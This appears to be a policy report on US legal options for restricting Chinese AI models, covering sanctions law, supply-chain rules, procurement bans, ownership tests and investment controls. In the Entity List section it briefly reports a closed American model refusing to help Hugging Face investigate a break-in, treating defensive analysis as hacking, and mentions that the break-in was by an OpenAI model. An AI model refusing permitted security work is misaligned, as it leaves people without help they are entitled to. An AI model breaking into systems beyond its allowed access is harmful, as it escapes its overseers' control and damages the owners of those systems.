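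American hosts would have a better argument if the government banned them from offering Kimi K3, because that would resemble the ban on hosting TikTok, which two judges blocked. A rule that only stopped money from reaching Moonshot, and left Americans free to run the model, would look less like a restriction on information. But it could have much the same effect, because Kimi K3's licence requires large hosts to have an agreement with Moonshot. A judge who looked at effects, as Nichols did, would have to decide whether the government or Moonshot's own terms were responsible for the loss of access.

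Congress can avoid the exemption by passing a new law. In 2024 it prohibited companies from distributing or maintaining TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld that law against a First Amendment challenge on 17 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok*. Three days later President Trump told the Attorney General to hold off enforcing it. The president can extend the law to other apps controlled by foreign adversaries, but only if users can see what other users post. Most chatbots don't show users each other's posts, so the law probably doesn't cover Kimi or DeepSeek.

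### What the Supreme Court's tariff ruling changed

The Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA in another respect on 20 February 2026, when six of the nine justices held in *Learning Resources* that the law does not authorise tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) summarises the reasoning. The statute uses nine verbs to describe the president's powers, including "regulate" and "prohibit", and none of them normally means raising revenue. The government argued that a power to forbid imports must include the milder power to tax them. The majority disagreed, calling tariffs "different in kind, not degree" from the law's other powers.

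This means the president could not use IEEPA to put even a small levy on tokens bought from Moonshot, but could still try to forbid the purchase altogether. The Court described the actions in IEEPA's nine verbs as ones a president might take when "sanctioning foreign actors", which is what a designation does. Justice Jackson, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that Congress had meant to give the president the power to freeze and control foreign property transactions. That view supports a blocking order against a named company.

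Opponents of a ban on all Chinese AI could still cite part of the ruling. Chief Justice Roberts, with Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for measures of great economic or political importance. They saw no exception for emergency laws. However, only three justices signed that part, and it does not bind lower courts. Opponents would also have to explain why the statute's word "prohibit" is not clear enough.

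### The technology supply-chain rules

The Commerce Department's rules on information and communications technology and services (ICTS) let it prohibit Americans from buying, importing, installing or using technology from a supplier under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, if it finds an unacceptable security risk. China is on the department's list of foreign adversaries, and the rules expressly cover AI. Unlike a sanctions designation, which cuts off a whole company, a ban under these rules can apply to a single product. For example, the department could forbid American businesses to use Moonshot's API but leave them free to run the company's published model weights.

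The ICTS rules are also subject to IEEPA's exemption for information, because they rest on a national emergency that President Trump declared under that law in May 2019. The TikTok order relied on the same emergency. A ban on a Chinese model under the ICTS rules could therefore face the objections that defeated the TikTok ban.

The closest precedent is Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. In June 2024 the Commerce Department used the ICTS rules to prohibit Kaspersky from selling its software to Americans, the first time it had banned a company's products in this way. New sales had to stop on 20 July and updates on 29 September. Customers who kept the software broke no law, but antivirus software soon loses its value without updates. Kaspersky closed its American business that summer.

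A hosted service such as Moonshot's API would be just as easy to cut off, since it stops working when the supplier stops responding to requests. Downloaded weights would keep working without updates, so the department would have to forbid their use and then find the users. It tried neither in the Kaspersky case. Kaspersky's software also carried no videos, articles or other expression, so there was little basis for arguing that the ban restricted informational materials.

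In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told federal agencies to stop using Kaspersky's products, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. The ban on private sales came seven years later. Within days after that, the Commerce Department put parts of the company on the Entity List, and the Treasury sanctioned twelve of its executives, though not the company itself.

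The ICTS rules also allow bans on a whole class of products. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a ban on certain car software and hardware with links to China or Russia. Axios reports that in the summer of 2025 the department circulated draft rules within the administration that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open-source models. The officials who stopped the plan to make American hosts liable for security breaches also stopped these rules.

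They did the same to the other ideas of 2025, including a proposed warning from the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. By July 2026, several of the opponents had left the administration, including White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and the success of Kimi K3 had revived interest in all of these measures.

One of them has since come back as a joint advisory, which the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published on 8 September 2026. It accuses DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. It has no legal force, and it is about how the companies treated American developers rather than the dangers of using their models.

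The administration chose not to address restrictions on Chinese models in its main AI policy of the summer. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* describes a voluntary arrangement under which developers let the government examine closed models before release. The arrangement does not restrict open models after they are released. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in the article, called restrictions on Chinese models a separate fight over access and procurement that was "still being negotiated".

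### Why the Entity List fits purchases badly

In 2025 the Commerce Department also considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List, the register of foreign parties that may not receive controlled American items without a licence. Someone who buys tokens from a listed company mainly sends it money, which is not an item under the export rules. Axios's report that listing would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license" therefore overstates the legal effect. Just Security calls the idea of using export controls on what Americans buy from abroad "puzzling".

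The Commerce Department put the Chinese developer Z.ai on the Entity List in January 2025. In July 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face needed help analysing a break-in by an OpenAI model. A closed American model refused because it treated the questions as attempted hacking, so Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM 5.2 on its own machines, according to Just Security. The listing did not prevent this because Hugging Face sent Z.ai nothing.

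A listing could still affect some purchases, because API customers send data as well as money. For a typical listed company, the licence requirement covers even everyday American software and technology. A programmer who pasted unpublished source code into Kimi for debugging might therefore be exporting that code to Moonshot. The bookkeeping start-up's account records are ordinary business data and probably would not count. If an American host sent Moonshot's engineers a private fix for their model, that could also be an export.

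A listing would harm Moonshot mainly by limiting what it could buy. It would need a licence for all American chips and much American software. Many American companies would probably also stop dealing with it out of caution, even when the law allowed such dealings. Axios' sources expected something similar, and one described "slower and more durable" pressure on companies that use Chinese models, through procurement rules, threats of listing and public campaigns.

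Just Security suggests that an American developer with a complaint about theft should go to the International Trade Commission instead. The commission can block imports that infringe intellectual property and order companies to stop dealing in those already in the country. But it would be a poor tool against a model such as Moonshot's, whose weights and tokens both arrive over the internet. In 2015 a federal appeals court held, in a dispute over digital designs for dental aligners, that the commission's power covers only physical articles, not electronic transmissions.

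### What federal agencies may buy

Agencies can refuse to buy a product without an emergency or a finding that the seller broke the law. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which grew out of the 2017 measures against Kaspersky, created an interagency council to investigate suppliers and recommend bans. According to Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain*, the Secretary of Homeland Security can turn a recommendation into an order for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. The first public order, in September 2025, was against Acronis, a software company based in Switzerland.

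DeepSeek was the next well-known target, when Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered federal civilian agencies to remove its AI from their systems. The order's original release date is 24 July 2026, eight days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, but the Federal Register, the government's official journal, did not publish it until 20 October. *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the fullest account of the order and quotes the official notice at length.

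The order requires civilian agencies to exclude DeepSeek and its affiliates from procurement, including from lists of approved products and online marketplaces. Agencies must also remove DeepSeek's products from their computer systems immediately or ask for an exception. They have 60 days from the order's issuance to apply and must give a compelling reason, such as harm to a critical function. CISA decides on each request. Counted from 24 July, the 60 days ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication. Bot Mutiny points out that the notice does not explain how to count the period.

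The order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates, so it does not stop agencies from buying from Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. In September, Reuters reported that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, a use the order would not forbid. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) stresses that the order also does not apply to private businesses or individuals, so they may keep using DeepSeek and paying for it.

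The order covers third-party products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations", but Bot Mutiny and other reports repeat that phrase without defining it, so it is unclear which products are included. The order presumably covers an application that sends requests to DeepSeek's API, and probably one that runs DeepSeek's weights on an American server. It is less clear whether it covers another company's model that learned from DeepSeek's outputs, or ordinary software whose programmers used DeepSeek to write some of the code. On the widest reading, a contractor would have to know how every model and program it supplied was developed.

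Most of the reasons DHS gives for the order concern data that DeepSeek's own service sends to China, so they do not apply to model weights on an American machine. But the department also warns that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". That concern applies to locally hosted copies and perhaps to models derived from them, but hardly to a spreadsheet program that someone debugged with DeepSeek's help.

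Contractors have to work this out for themselves. After the Acronis order, companies that signed new federal contracts or changed existing ones could no longer supply Acronis products to the agencies concerned, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). Contractors must also make a reasonable inquiry into their supply chains, according to Crowell & Moring, and check for new orders at least every three months, according to Mondaq's *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains and National Security*. If the bookkeeping start-up sold its software to a civilian agency and ran it on DeepSeek through a small American host, it would have to change models or lose the agency as a customer. DeepSeek would lose no revenue, because the host had paid it nothing.

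The rule on TikTok is stricter. DHS's *FAR Class Deviation 25-23*, a guide to recent changes in purchasing rules, describes a ban that covers contractors' information technology as well as the government's. A similar rule for DeepSeek would affect far more private companies than the October notice does.

Other government bans on DeepSeek came earlier. The Commerce Department banned it from government devices in 2025, and the Navy told its members not to use it (Farrell, *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies*, 2026). Texas, New York and Virginia had restricted it on state devices by 11 February 2025 (Inside Global Tech, *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek*, 2025). A federal law of December 2025 addressed its use in the intelligence agencies' national security systems, which the DHS order does not cover.

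The Pentagon separately keeps a list of what it considers Chinese military companies, which could affect Alibaba and other large Chinese companies. It is known as the 1260H list, after a section of a defence law. Being listed brings no automatic sanctions, but since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been unable to sign contracts with listed companies, with some exceptions. From 30 June 2027 it also may not buy goods or services that include theirs (DLA Piper, 2026). This second restriction could matter more for AI, because it would apply to an American contractor whose product contains a listed company's model.

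The Pentagon posted a new version of its list of Chinese military companies on 13 February 2026 and withdrew it almost at once. *Chinese Company Names Suddenly 'Withdrawn' From Federal US Government List* (2026), a Military.com report, links the episode to preparations for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. It also describes angry responses from listed companies, including the search and AI company Baidu, which "categorically rejects" its inclusion. A new official version followed in June, announced in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026).

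### The disclosure plan

The newest proposal, which the Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy have discussed, would make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI models. Sources in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne said the aim was to discourage reliance on Chinese models without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would lead to a formal rule. The sources also did not say which law would let the government require such a notice, and a company might well challenge it as compelled speech.

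Disclosure would affect companies that a payment restriction would not. Airbnb, the home-rental company, uses Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent. It told Reuters that it uses only a few Chinese models, all open-source and all through approved American providers. Alibaba may therefore earn nothing from Airbnb, in which case a ban on paying Alibaba would change little. But under the plan Airbnb would have to disclose that it uses Qwen, and if the notice named only the model, many customers might wrongly assume that their data goes to China. The start-up in the example would presumably face the same choice whether it bought from Moonshot or downloaded the weights, unless the rule exempted small companies.

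Congress has begun to apply this kind of pressure. Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China, opened an investigation this year into American companies' use of Chinese AI. They wrote to Airbnb and to the delivery company DoorDash, which uses Kimi for some internal tasks. They also wrote to Anysphere, now part of SpaceX, whose Composer 2 coding model began as a version of Kimi. Moolenaar welcomed the disclosure plan, but said that risks remain even when companies run the models on their own infrastructure.

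### Bills in Congress

The most sweeping bill is the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced in January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 model became famous. According to BitDegree's *New US Bill Could Ban AI Trade with China*, it would prohibit Americans from importing AI technology linked to China, exporting American AI technology to China, or doing or funding AI research there. Individuals could be fined up to $1 million and companies up to $100 million, and the maximum prison sentence would be 20 years.

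Hawley's bill would reach all four of the start-up's routes. Downloading Kimi K3 from China would count as an import even though no money changed hands, so the bill is a release control as well as a payment restriction. As an ordinary act of Congress, it would not depend on IEEPA or its exemption, but courts could still review it under the First Amendment. Ben Brooks, a Harvard researcher, warned that it could "kill open-source" development. The bill has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

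Two narrower bills would extend the government's own bans. The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, from February 2025, has lost most of its purpose, at least for civilian agencies, now that DHS has acted. The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would go further than the DHS order by covering AI from any company under a foreign adversary's control. The procurement council would keep a public list of such products, and agencies could not buy or use them without an exception. That act would probably have covered the Alibaba model on the federal website. Neither bill appears to have passed on its own, and both have the same January deadline.

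The RESTRICT Act, a 2023 bill that lapsed in January 2025, would have given the Commerce Department a power over foreign technology that did not depend on IEEPA and so was not limited by that law's exemption for information. Just Security reports that the proposed Great American AI Act would make a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, responsible for a network of auditors who test advanced models. The act would treat a Chinese model much like an American one, and would affect spending only if access to the American market came to depend on passing the tests.

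## How do ownership rules decide which companies count as Chinese?

American ownership rules do not share a single definition of a Chinese company. Financial sanctions and the Entity List restrict named companies, and an ownership test extends the restriction to businesses those companies own. The test does not depend on nationality, so it can cover the German subsidiary of a restricted Chinese manufacturer but not a Beijing start-up with no restricted owner.

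Other rules apply to a whole class of companies without naming them, such as Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese-owned customers, the ICTS supply-chain rules, and the November 2026 rule on chips in data centres. These rules need a definition of "Chinese", and each has its own.

| Test | What brings a company under it | Ownership needed | Control without ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFAC's 50 percent rule | Owners under Treasury sanctions | 50% or more | Not enough by itself |
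| BIS Affiliates Rule (suspended) | Owners on the Entity List and some related lists | 50% or more | A warning sign only |
| Anthropic's policy | Owners with headquarters in China or another unsupported region | More than 50% | Counts, but Anthropic does not define it |
| Ultimate-parent test | Headquarters in China, or a top company there | No set percentage | Depends on what makes a company a "parent" |
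| ICTS rules | Any of several ties to China or another foreign adversary | No minimum | Counts |

The ICTS wording is the broadest. It covers companies that a foreign adversary owns or controls, or that are "subject to the jurisdiction or direction" of one. The definition in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, includes anyone, anywhere, who acts as an adversary's agent; Chinese citizens who are not American citizens or permanent residents; companies headquartered or incorporated in China; and companies elsewhere that any of these control. Control can come from a majority or dominant minority of the votes, seats on the board or a contract.

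WireScreen, which sells data on the ownership of Chinese companies, explains that the definition in the ICTS rules can apply to a product's designer, developer, manufacturer or supplier. A model that Moonshot developed could therefore fall under the rules even when an American host supplies it.

### What the percentages add up to

The next table covers five ownership structures. It assumes that every Chinese owner is on the relevant government list and has its headquarters in China.

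| Structure | Chinese share if the stakes are multiplied | OFAC and the Affiliates Rule | Anthropic's "more than 50%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company owns 50% of A, and A owns 50% of B | 25% of B | B restricted | B not excluded |
| Two Chinese companies own 30% and 20% of A | 50% of A | A restricted | A not excluded |
| A Chinese and an American company own half each of A | 50% of A | A restricted | A not excluded |
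| A Chinese company owns 60% of A, and A owns 60% of B | 36% of B | B restricted | Depends on how Anthropic counts |
| A Chinese company owns 49% of A, and A owns all of B | 49% of B | B not restricted | B not excluded |

OFAC works down the ownership chain one company at a time instead of multiplying the percentages. In the first structure, a sanctioned company owns half of A, so OFAC treats A as blocked, and because A owns half of B, it treats B as blocked too. In its published FAQs, OFAC defines indirect ownership as ownership through companies in which blocked parties own 50% or more. If each company in a chain owned half of the next, the sanctioned owner's share of the profits five levels down would be about 3%, and the restriction would still apply.

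In the last structure, by contrast, neither A nor B is blocked, even though the sanctioned company is entitled to 49% of B's profits, almost twice its share in the first structure. The test is a poor measure of how much money reaches a sanctioned owner. Its advantage is that a bank only has to check whether each link in the chain reaches 50%.

Stakes that different sanctioned owners hold in the same company are added together, even if the owners are unconnected, so stakes of 30% and 20% are enough to reach the 50% threshold. Direct and indirect stakes also add up. Suppose a sanctioned company owns 10% of B directly and 50% of A, which owns another 40% of B. Because A is itself blocked, its whole 40% stake counts rather than half of it, and B reaches 50% instead of 30%.

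The equal joint venture would be covered by a threshold of "50 percent or more" but not by Anthropic's threshold of "more than 50%". Anthropic could still refuse it, because its policy also excludes companies whose ownership structures "subject them to control" from China. If the Chinese partner chose the chief executive, for example, Anthropic might well see that as control. But the policy doesn't list what counts as control, so the joint venture could not be sure in advance whether it was excluded.

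Anthropic also doesn't explain how to calculate an indirect stake. In the fourth structure, A might be a Singapore holding company and B a software business in Jakarta. If Anthropic assesses each level of ownership in turn, as OFAC does, B counts as majority Chinese-owned and loses access to Claude. If it multiplies the stakes instead, B is 36% Chinese-owned and keeps its access.

BIS issued its data-centre rule on 16 November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The rule's ultimate-parent test doesn't require adding up ownership stakes, and it is easy to apply when one company holds a clear majority at each level. But an equal joint venture may have two companies at the top, and the term "ultimate parent" doesn't specify which one counts.

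### The Affiliates Rule

Before September 2025, BIS applied each Entity List entry only to the listed company and any parts that were not legally separate, such as branch offices. A separately incorporated subsidiary could keep buying American goods unless BIS listed it too. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, had 131 majority-owned subsidiaries outside the restrictions in the summer of 2025, according to The Wire China. BIS worried that listed companies were setting up new subsidiaries to keep ordering American goods, and it had to find and list them one by one.

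The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, made the restrictions on listed companies apply automatically to foreign companies they own. *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), published by BIS in the Federal Register, sets the threshold at 50% ownership, direct or indirect, by one or more listed companies combined. For example, a Singapore company half owned by the listed company Z.ai would need a licence for the same American software and equipment as Z.ai itself. The rule also covers companies owned by parties on BIS's Military End-User List or under certain Treasury sanctions.

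When a company's owners face different licence terms, the strictest terms apply to the company. In BIS's example, Company A needs a licence for every American item, and BIS normally refuses it. Company B needs a licence only for some items, and BIS decides case by case. A owns 35% of Company C, and B owns 15%. A's terms apply to C, and would still apply if the two stakes were swapped. C owns half of Company D, so A's terms apply to D too.

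According to Kharon, another company that sells ownership data, the rule doesn't apply to companies based in the United States, even if a listed Chinese company owns all of them, because selling to them is not an export. Kharon also says the rule covers a listed company's subsidiaries but not its parent, unless BIS lists the parent separately. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a law firm, adds that being on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies does not trigger the rule.

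The heaviest burden on American sellers may be having to find out who owns their customers. Suppose the bookkeeping start-up gets an order from a logistics company in Dubai that wants to install the software on its own machines. The start-up learns that a listed Chinese manufacturer owns part of the customer, but can't find out how much. Under a provision called Red Flag 29, it must establish the percentage, obtain a licence or find an exception that applies. If it ships the software without doing so and the stake turns out to be 50%, BIS can penalise it even though it didn't know.

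A listed company's stake of less than 50% in another company does not create a licence requirement by itself. But BIS treats a "significant minority" stake, or directors who sit on both companies' boards, as a sign that goods might end up with the listed company, and the seller is then supposed to investigate further. BIS can also list a company with a stake below 50% if BIS has specific reasons, and a company with a stake above 50% can ask BIS for an exemption.

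Most estimates of how many companies the rule adds come from firms that sell the data needed to comply with it. WireScreen (2025) counted about 1,300 China-related parties on the Entity List and more than 20,000 Chinese companies once it included their subsidiaries. That total includes companies that have closed, so fewer could place an order. Only about a third of the listed companies had an active subsidiary above the threshold, which suggests that large corporate groups account for much of the increase. Sayari (2025) estimated that the rule would add tens of thousands of unlisted companies worldwide. Before BIS published the rule, when the Entity List had 3,396 parties, Kharon had found thousands of subsidiaries in nearly 100 countries and territories.

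BIS expected only a small increase in paperwork. It estimated that suspending the rule for a year would mean 245 fewer licence applications (Federal Register, 2025). That number can be far smaller than 20,000 because many of the 20,000 companies may never buy anything from the United States, and sellers may drop a doubtful customer rather than apply. USCBC (2025), an association of American companies that do business in China, complained to BIS that exporters were pausing lawful shipments and losing customers to foreign competitors that did not have to trace ownership.

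The rule was in force for only six weeks. On 10 November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce with China, and it was due to return automatically on 10 November 2026. Four days before the suspension was due to end, BIS filed a notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which moved the return to 10 January 2027. According to Kharon, Treasury Secretary Bessent had signalled the extension in September.

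Until then, the older standard applies, as Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains. A seller may deal with a separately incorporated subsidiary unless the subsidiary acts as a front for its listed parent. If the rule returns in January, some companies may have no time to adjust. The original text gave certain joint ventures with companies from allied countries a temporary licence, but that licence expired on 28 November 2025, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2025).

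### Giving up shares but keeping control

A fixed ownership threshold gives owners a reason to keep their stake just below it. Suppose OFAC was about to sanction Moonshot, which owned 55% of a sales company in Singapore. A week before the sanctions, Moonshot could sell 10% of the company to its founder's cousin for a token price, leaving itself with 45%. If only the percentage counted, American hosts could keep dealing with the sales company.

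OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (31 March 2026) addresses such transfers. If a sanctioned owner gives up property only on paper, OFAC still treats the property as blocked. The guidance lists warning signs, including a price no independent buyer would get, a buyer from the owner's family, a sale close to the date of the sanctions, and an owner who stays involved afterwards. The Singapore sale would show at least three of these signs. A sale to an unrelated company at a market price would look much less like a sham.

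The guidance isn't legally binding, but OFAC has imposed large penalties in similar cases. In June 2025 it fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, about $216 million for managing a sanctioned Russian oligarch's investment through his nephew and for failing to comply with a subpoena. OFAC found that the firm knew the nephew was acting for the oligarch.

Davis Polk, a law firm, argues that the guidance undermines the 50 percent rule. Companies had understood that a sanctioned person could control a business without getting it blocked, as long as they owned less than half. The guidance seems to make influence enough to block a business in some cases, and OFAC gives no example of how a company could clear up a warning sign. There are also ordinary reasons for families to put money in trusts and for owners to sell shares before sanctions are imposed. Davis Polk's argument is strongest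 for businesses that a sanctioned person never owned half of. It is weaker for the cousin's 10%, because the 50 percent rule would have little effect if OFAC had to accept that sale as genuine.

### ByteDance and companies controlled by contract

ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, is Chinese by the location of its headquarters but not by majority ownership. It is incorporated in the Cayman Islands and has its headquarters in Beijing. In a 2024 court filing, TikTok and ByteDance said that global institutional investors owned about 58% of the company, its founder, Zhang Yiming, owned 21%, and employees owned 21%.

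Anthropic excludes ByteDance because ByteDance is headquartered in Beijing and Anthropic doesn't serve China. Anthropic's majority-ownership rule would not exclude ByteDance, because Chinese companies don't own most of its shares. The rule does exclude a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, because the subsidiary's sole owner is headquartered in Beijing. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, citing the Financial Times, names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies the policy could affect.

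If ByteDance moved its headquarters to Singapore, it would no longer clearly fall under Anthropic's percentage rule or the ultimate-parent test, even if its shareholders, staff and founder stayed the same. The ICTS definition might still apply, because its founder, Zhang, is a Chinese citizen and could control the company with less than half of its shares. ByteDance's shareholders and headquarters would not matter under OFAC's rule. If OFAC put ByteDance on the sanctions list, the rule would block every company at least half owned by ByteDance, but not the American funds that own part of ByteDance.

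Many Chinese internet companies, including Alibaba, use contracts to separate ownership from control. Chinese law limits foreign ownership of some internet businesses, so Chinese citizens own the company that holds the operating licences. An offshore holding company, often in the Cayman Islands, sells shares to foreign investors. It signs contracts through a Chinese subsidiary that entitle it to the licensed company's profits and let it direct the business. Accountants call the licensed company a variable interest entity.

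Tests that count shares can miss companies in this structure. If BIS listed only the Cayman company, the Affiliates Rule would not cover the licensed company, because the Cayman company owns none of its shares. Kharon confirms that the rule does not apply to companies that a listed party merely controls. If BIS listed only the licensed company, the rule would not cover the Cayman company either, because it isn't a subsidiary of the licensed company. BIS can close this gap by listing both companies, if it knows about both. The ICTS definition avoids the gap because it counts control by contract. A test based on headquarters also works if "headquarters" means the office where managers run the company rather than its registered address.

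### Small stakes and investment funds

A Chinese investor with 15% of an AI company is far below every 50% threshold, but other American rules use lower thresholds. Under a federal telecommunications regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Terms and definitions*, a 10% stake is enough for one company to count as "owned by" another. The 2024 law on TikTok uses 20%, and ByteDance kept 19.9% of TikTok's American business under the later deal.

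A lower threshold is harder to avoid by selling a few shares, but it covers many more companies in which the Chinese investor has little say. BIS chose 50% partly because exporters already used that figure for sanctions. When it published the Affiliates Rule, it asked the public whether the threshold should be lower.

Investment funds complicate the calculation because one firm manages the money and others supply it. A manager in Singapore might invest mostly on behalf of companies in Shenzhen. None of the fund's stakes would count as Chinese under a rule based on the manager's headquarters, but most would under a rule based on the source of the money. It is also unclear how to count several minority stakes, such as when three Chinese funds each own 20% of a company and together hold 60%. Anthropic's policy refers to ownership by "companies" in the plural, which suggests that Anthropic would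 add the stakes together, but the policy isn't explicit.

### Manus

Manus sells an AI agent, software that carries out tasks such as research with little human help. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). In spring 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company. Manus then closed its Chinese offices, laid off employees and moved to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) describes the company's incorporation there as a way around American limits on investment in Chinese AI.

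On 29 December 2025 Meta, the American owner of Facebook, bought Manus for more than $2 billion. The Chinese government ordered Meta to undo the purchase in April 2026. By June, early investors including Tencent and the venture capital firms HSG and ZhenFund were planning to buy the company back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In August Manus announced it would become independent again and delete some of the user data generated since Meta's purchase.

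The separation was complete by 8 October, when Butterfly Effect announced that it had raised more than $500 million. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital were the lead investors, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also took part, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars.

While Meta owned Manus, every test based on shares or headquarters would have classified it as American or Singaporean, but Beijing could still force the sale to be reversed. Share ownership can therefore understate the Chinese government's influence over a company, which supports the broader wording on control in the ICTS rules and Anthropic's policy.

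It is harder to say whether Manus counts as Chinese now. In July, Tencent was in talks to become its largest shareholder (Dina, 2026, *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder*), but the company doesn't appear to have published the final percentages. Anthropic's policy excludes Manus if investors headquartered in China together hold more than half of it. Even then, the Affiliates Rule would apply only if those investors were on one of the lists it covers. Under the ICTS rules, a large Tencent stake could be a dominant minority, and Chinese founders might count as well.

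The ultimate-parent test gives the clearest result. Manus is not Chinese under it, because its parent, Butterfly Effect, is a Singapore company. But AsiaOne mentions a June report that Manus was considering a joint venture incorporated in China to prepare for a share listing in Hong Kong. If the new company sat at the top of the group and had its headquarters in China, Manus would become Chinese under that test, even if its product and staff stayed the same.

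### Chinese investment in American AI companies

The tests described so far determine who may buy or sell, but the United States also controls investment, including foreign stakes in American companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency group led by the Treasury, reviews these stakes for national security risks. It can attach conditions to a deal or recommend that the president block it. Most filings are voluntary, but the committee can also open a review after a deal has closed.

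CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control, meaning the power to decide important matters, even if the investor's stake is below 50%. Since a 2018 law, it can also review some smaller stakes that don't give control, in companies that work with critical technology or infrastructure or hold sensitive data about Americans. Whether it can review these depends more on the investor's rights than on the size of the stake.

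Suppose a Chinese fund offers to buy 8% of the bookkeeping start-up, which holds financial records on more than a million Americans. If the fund also wants a seat on the board, CFIUS can probably review the deal. If it wants only a share of the profits, with no vote on how the company uses its data and no access to technical secrets, CFIUS probably cannot review the deal. In a February 2025 memorandum, President Trump promised to restrict Chinese investment in American technology but continued to welcome such passive stakes.

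The committee can also review deals that have already closed. TikTok's American business grew partly out of Musical.ly, an app that ByteDance bought in 2017 without a CFIUS review. The committee later examined the purchase, and in August 2020 Trump ordered ByteDance to give up the business. CFIUS reviews matter for AI services because the Affiliates Rule does not cover companies based in the United States. If a listed Chinese company bought an American cloud provider, a CFIUS review could stop it from gaining access to the provider's computers through ownership.

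### American investment in Chinese AI companies

A separate programme restricts American investment in Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, quantum computing and AI. President Biden ordered it in 2023, and the Treasury's first rules took effect in January 2025. The rules ban American investors from some deals and require them to report others to the Treasury.

For AI, the current rules depend largely on how much computing a company uses to train its models. They ban investment in a company that trains a model using more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and require a report if the model uses more than 10<sup>23</sup>. Lower limits apply to some biological models. The rules also ban investment in companies that develop models for military use or mass surveillance, however much computing they use.

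A common estimate of training computation is six calculations per active weight per token of training text. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, used about 32 billion weights at a time and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. If that were the only model considered, an American could have invested in Moonshot and would only have had to report the investment.

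Under these rules, a company counts as Chinese if its headquarters, incorporation or main place of business is in China, or if Chinese citizens, companies and government bodies together hold at least 50% of its shares, votes or board power. Unlike Anthropic's percentage, this one includes individuals' holdings. Manus would therefore still have counted as Chinese after moving to Singapore if its Chinese founders and investors still held half of it. The rules may not have applied to Manus anyway, because it built its agent largely on other companies' models and may never have trained one large enough to be covered.

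In December 2025 Congress put the programme into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the technologies covered and extends the restrictions to more countries, including Russia and Iran. The Treasury proposed rules to implement it on 22 October 2026. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) explains that these rules would ban American investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system. The size of Kimi K2 would then no longer matter, and a company such as Manus could fall under the ban if it still counted as Chinese.

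Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) calls the proposed bans "uncharacteristically broad" for an administration that has mostly been relaxed about technology controls. The bans are not yet in force, and the US Treasury is accepting comments on the proposal until 7 December 2026 (*Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations*, 2026). A former trade official said the proposal was only the first step in "a fairly long process" (Wiseman and Tang, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, 2026).

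Moonshot gets more money from investors than from customers, so an investment ban could in principle hurt it more than a payment ban. But the ban matters only to the extent that the money is American. The investors that Manus named in October were mostly Chinese firms, and it still raised more than $500 million.

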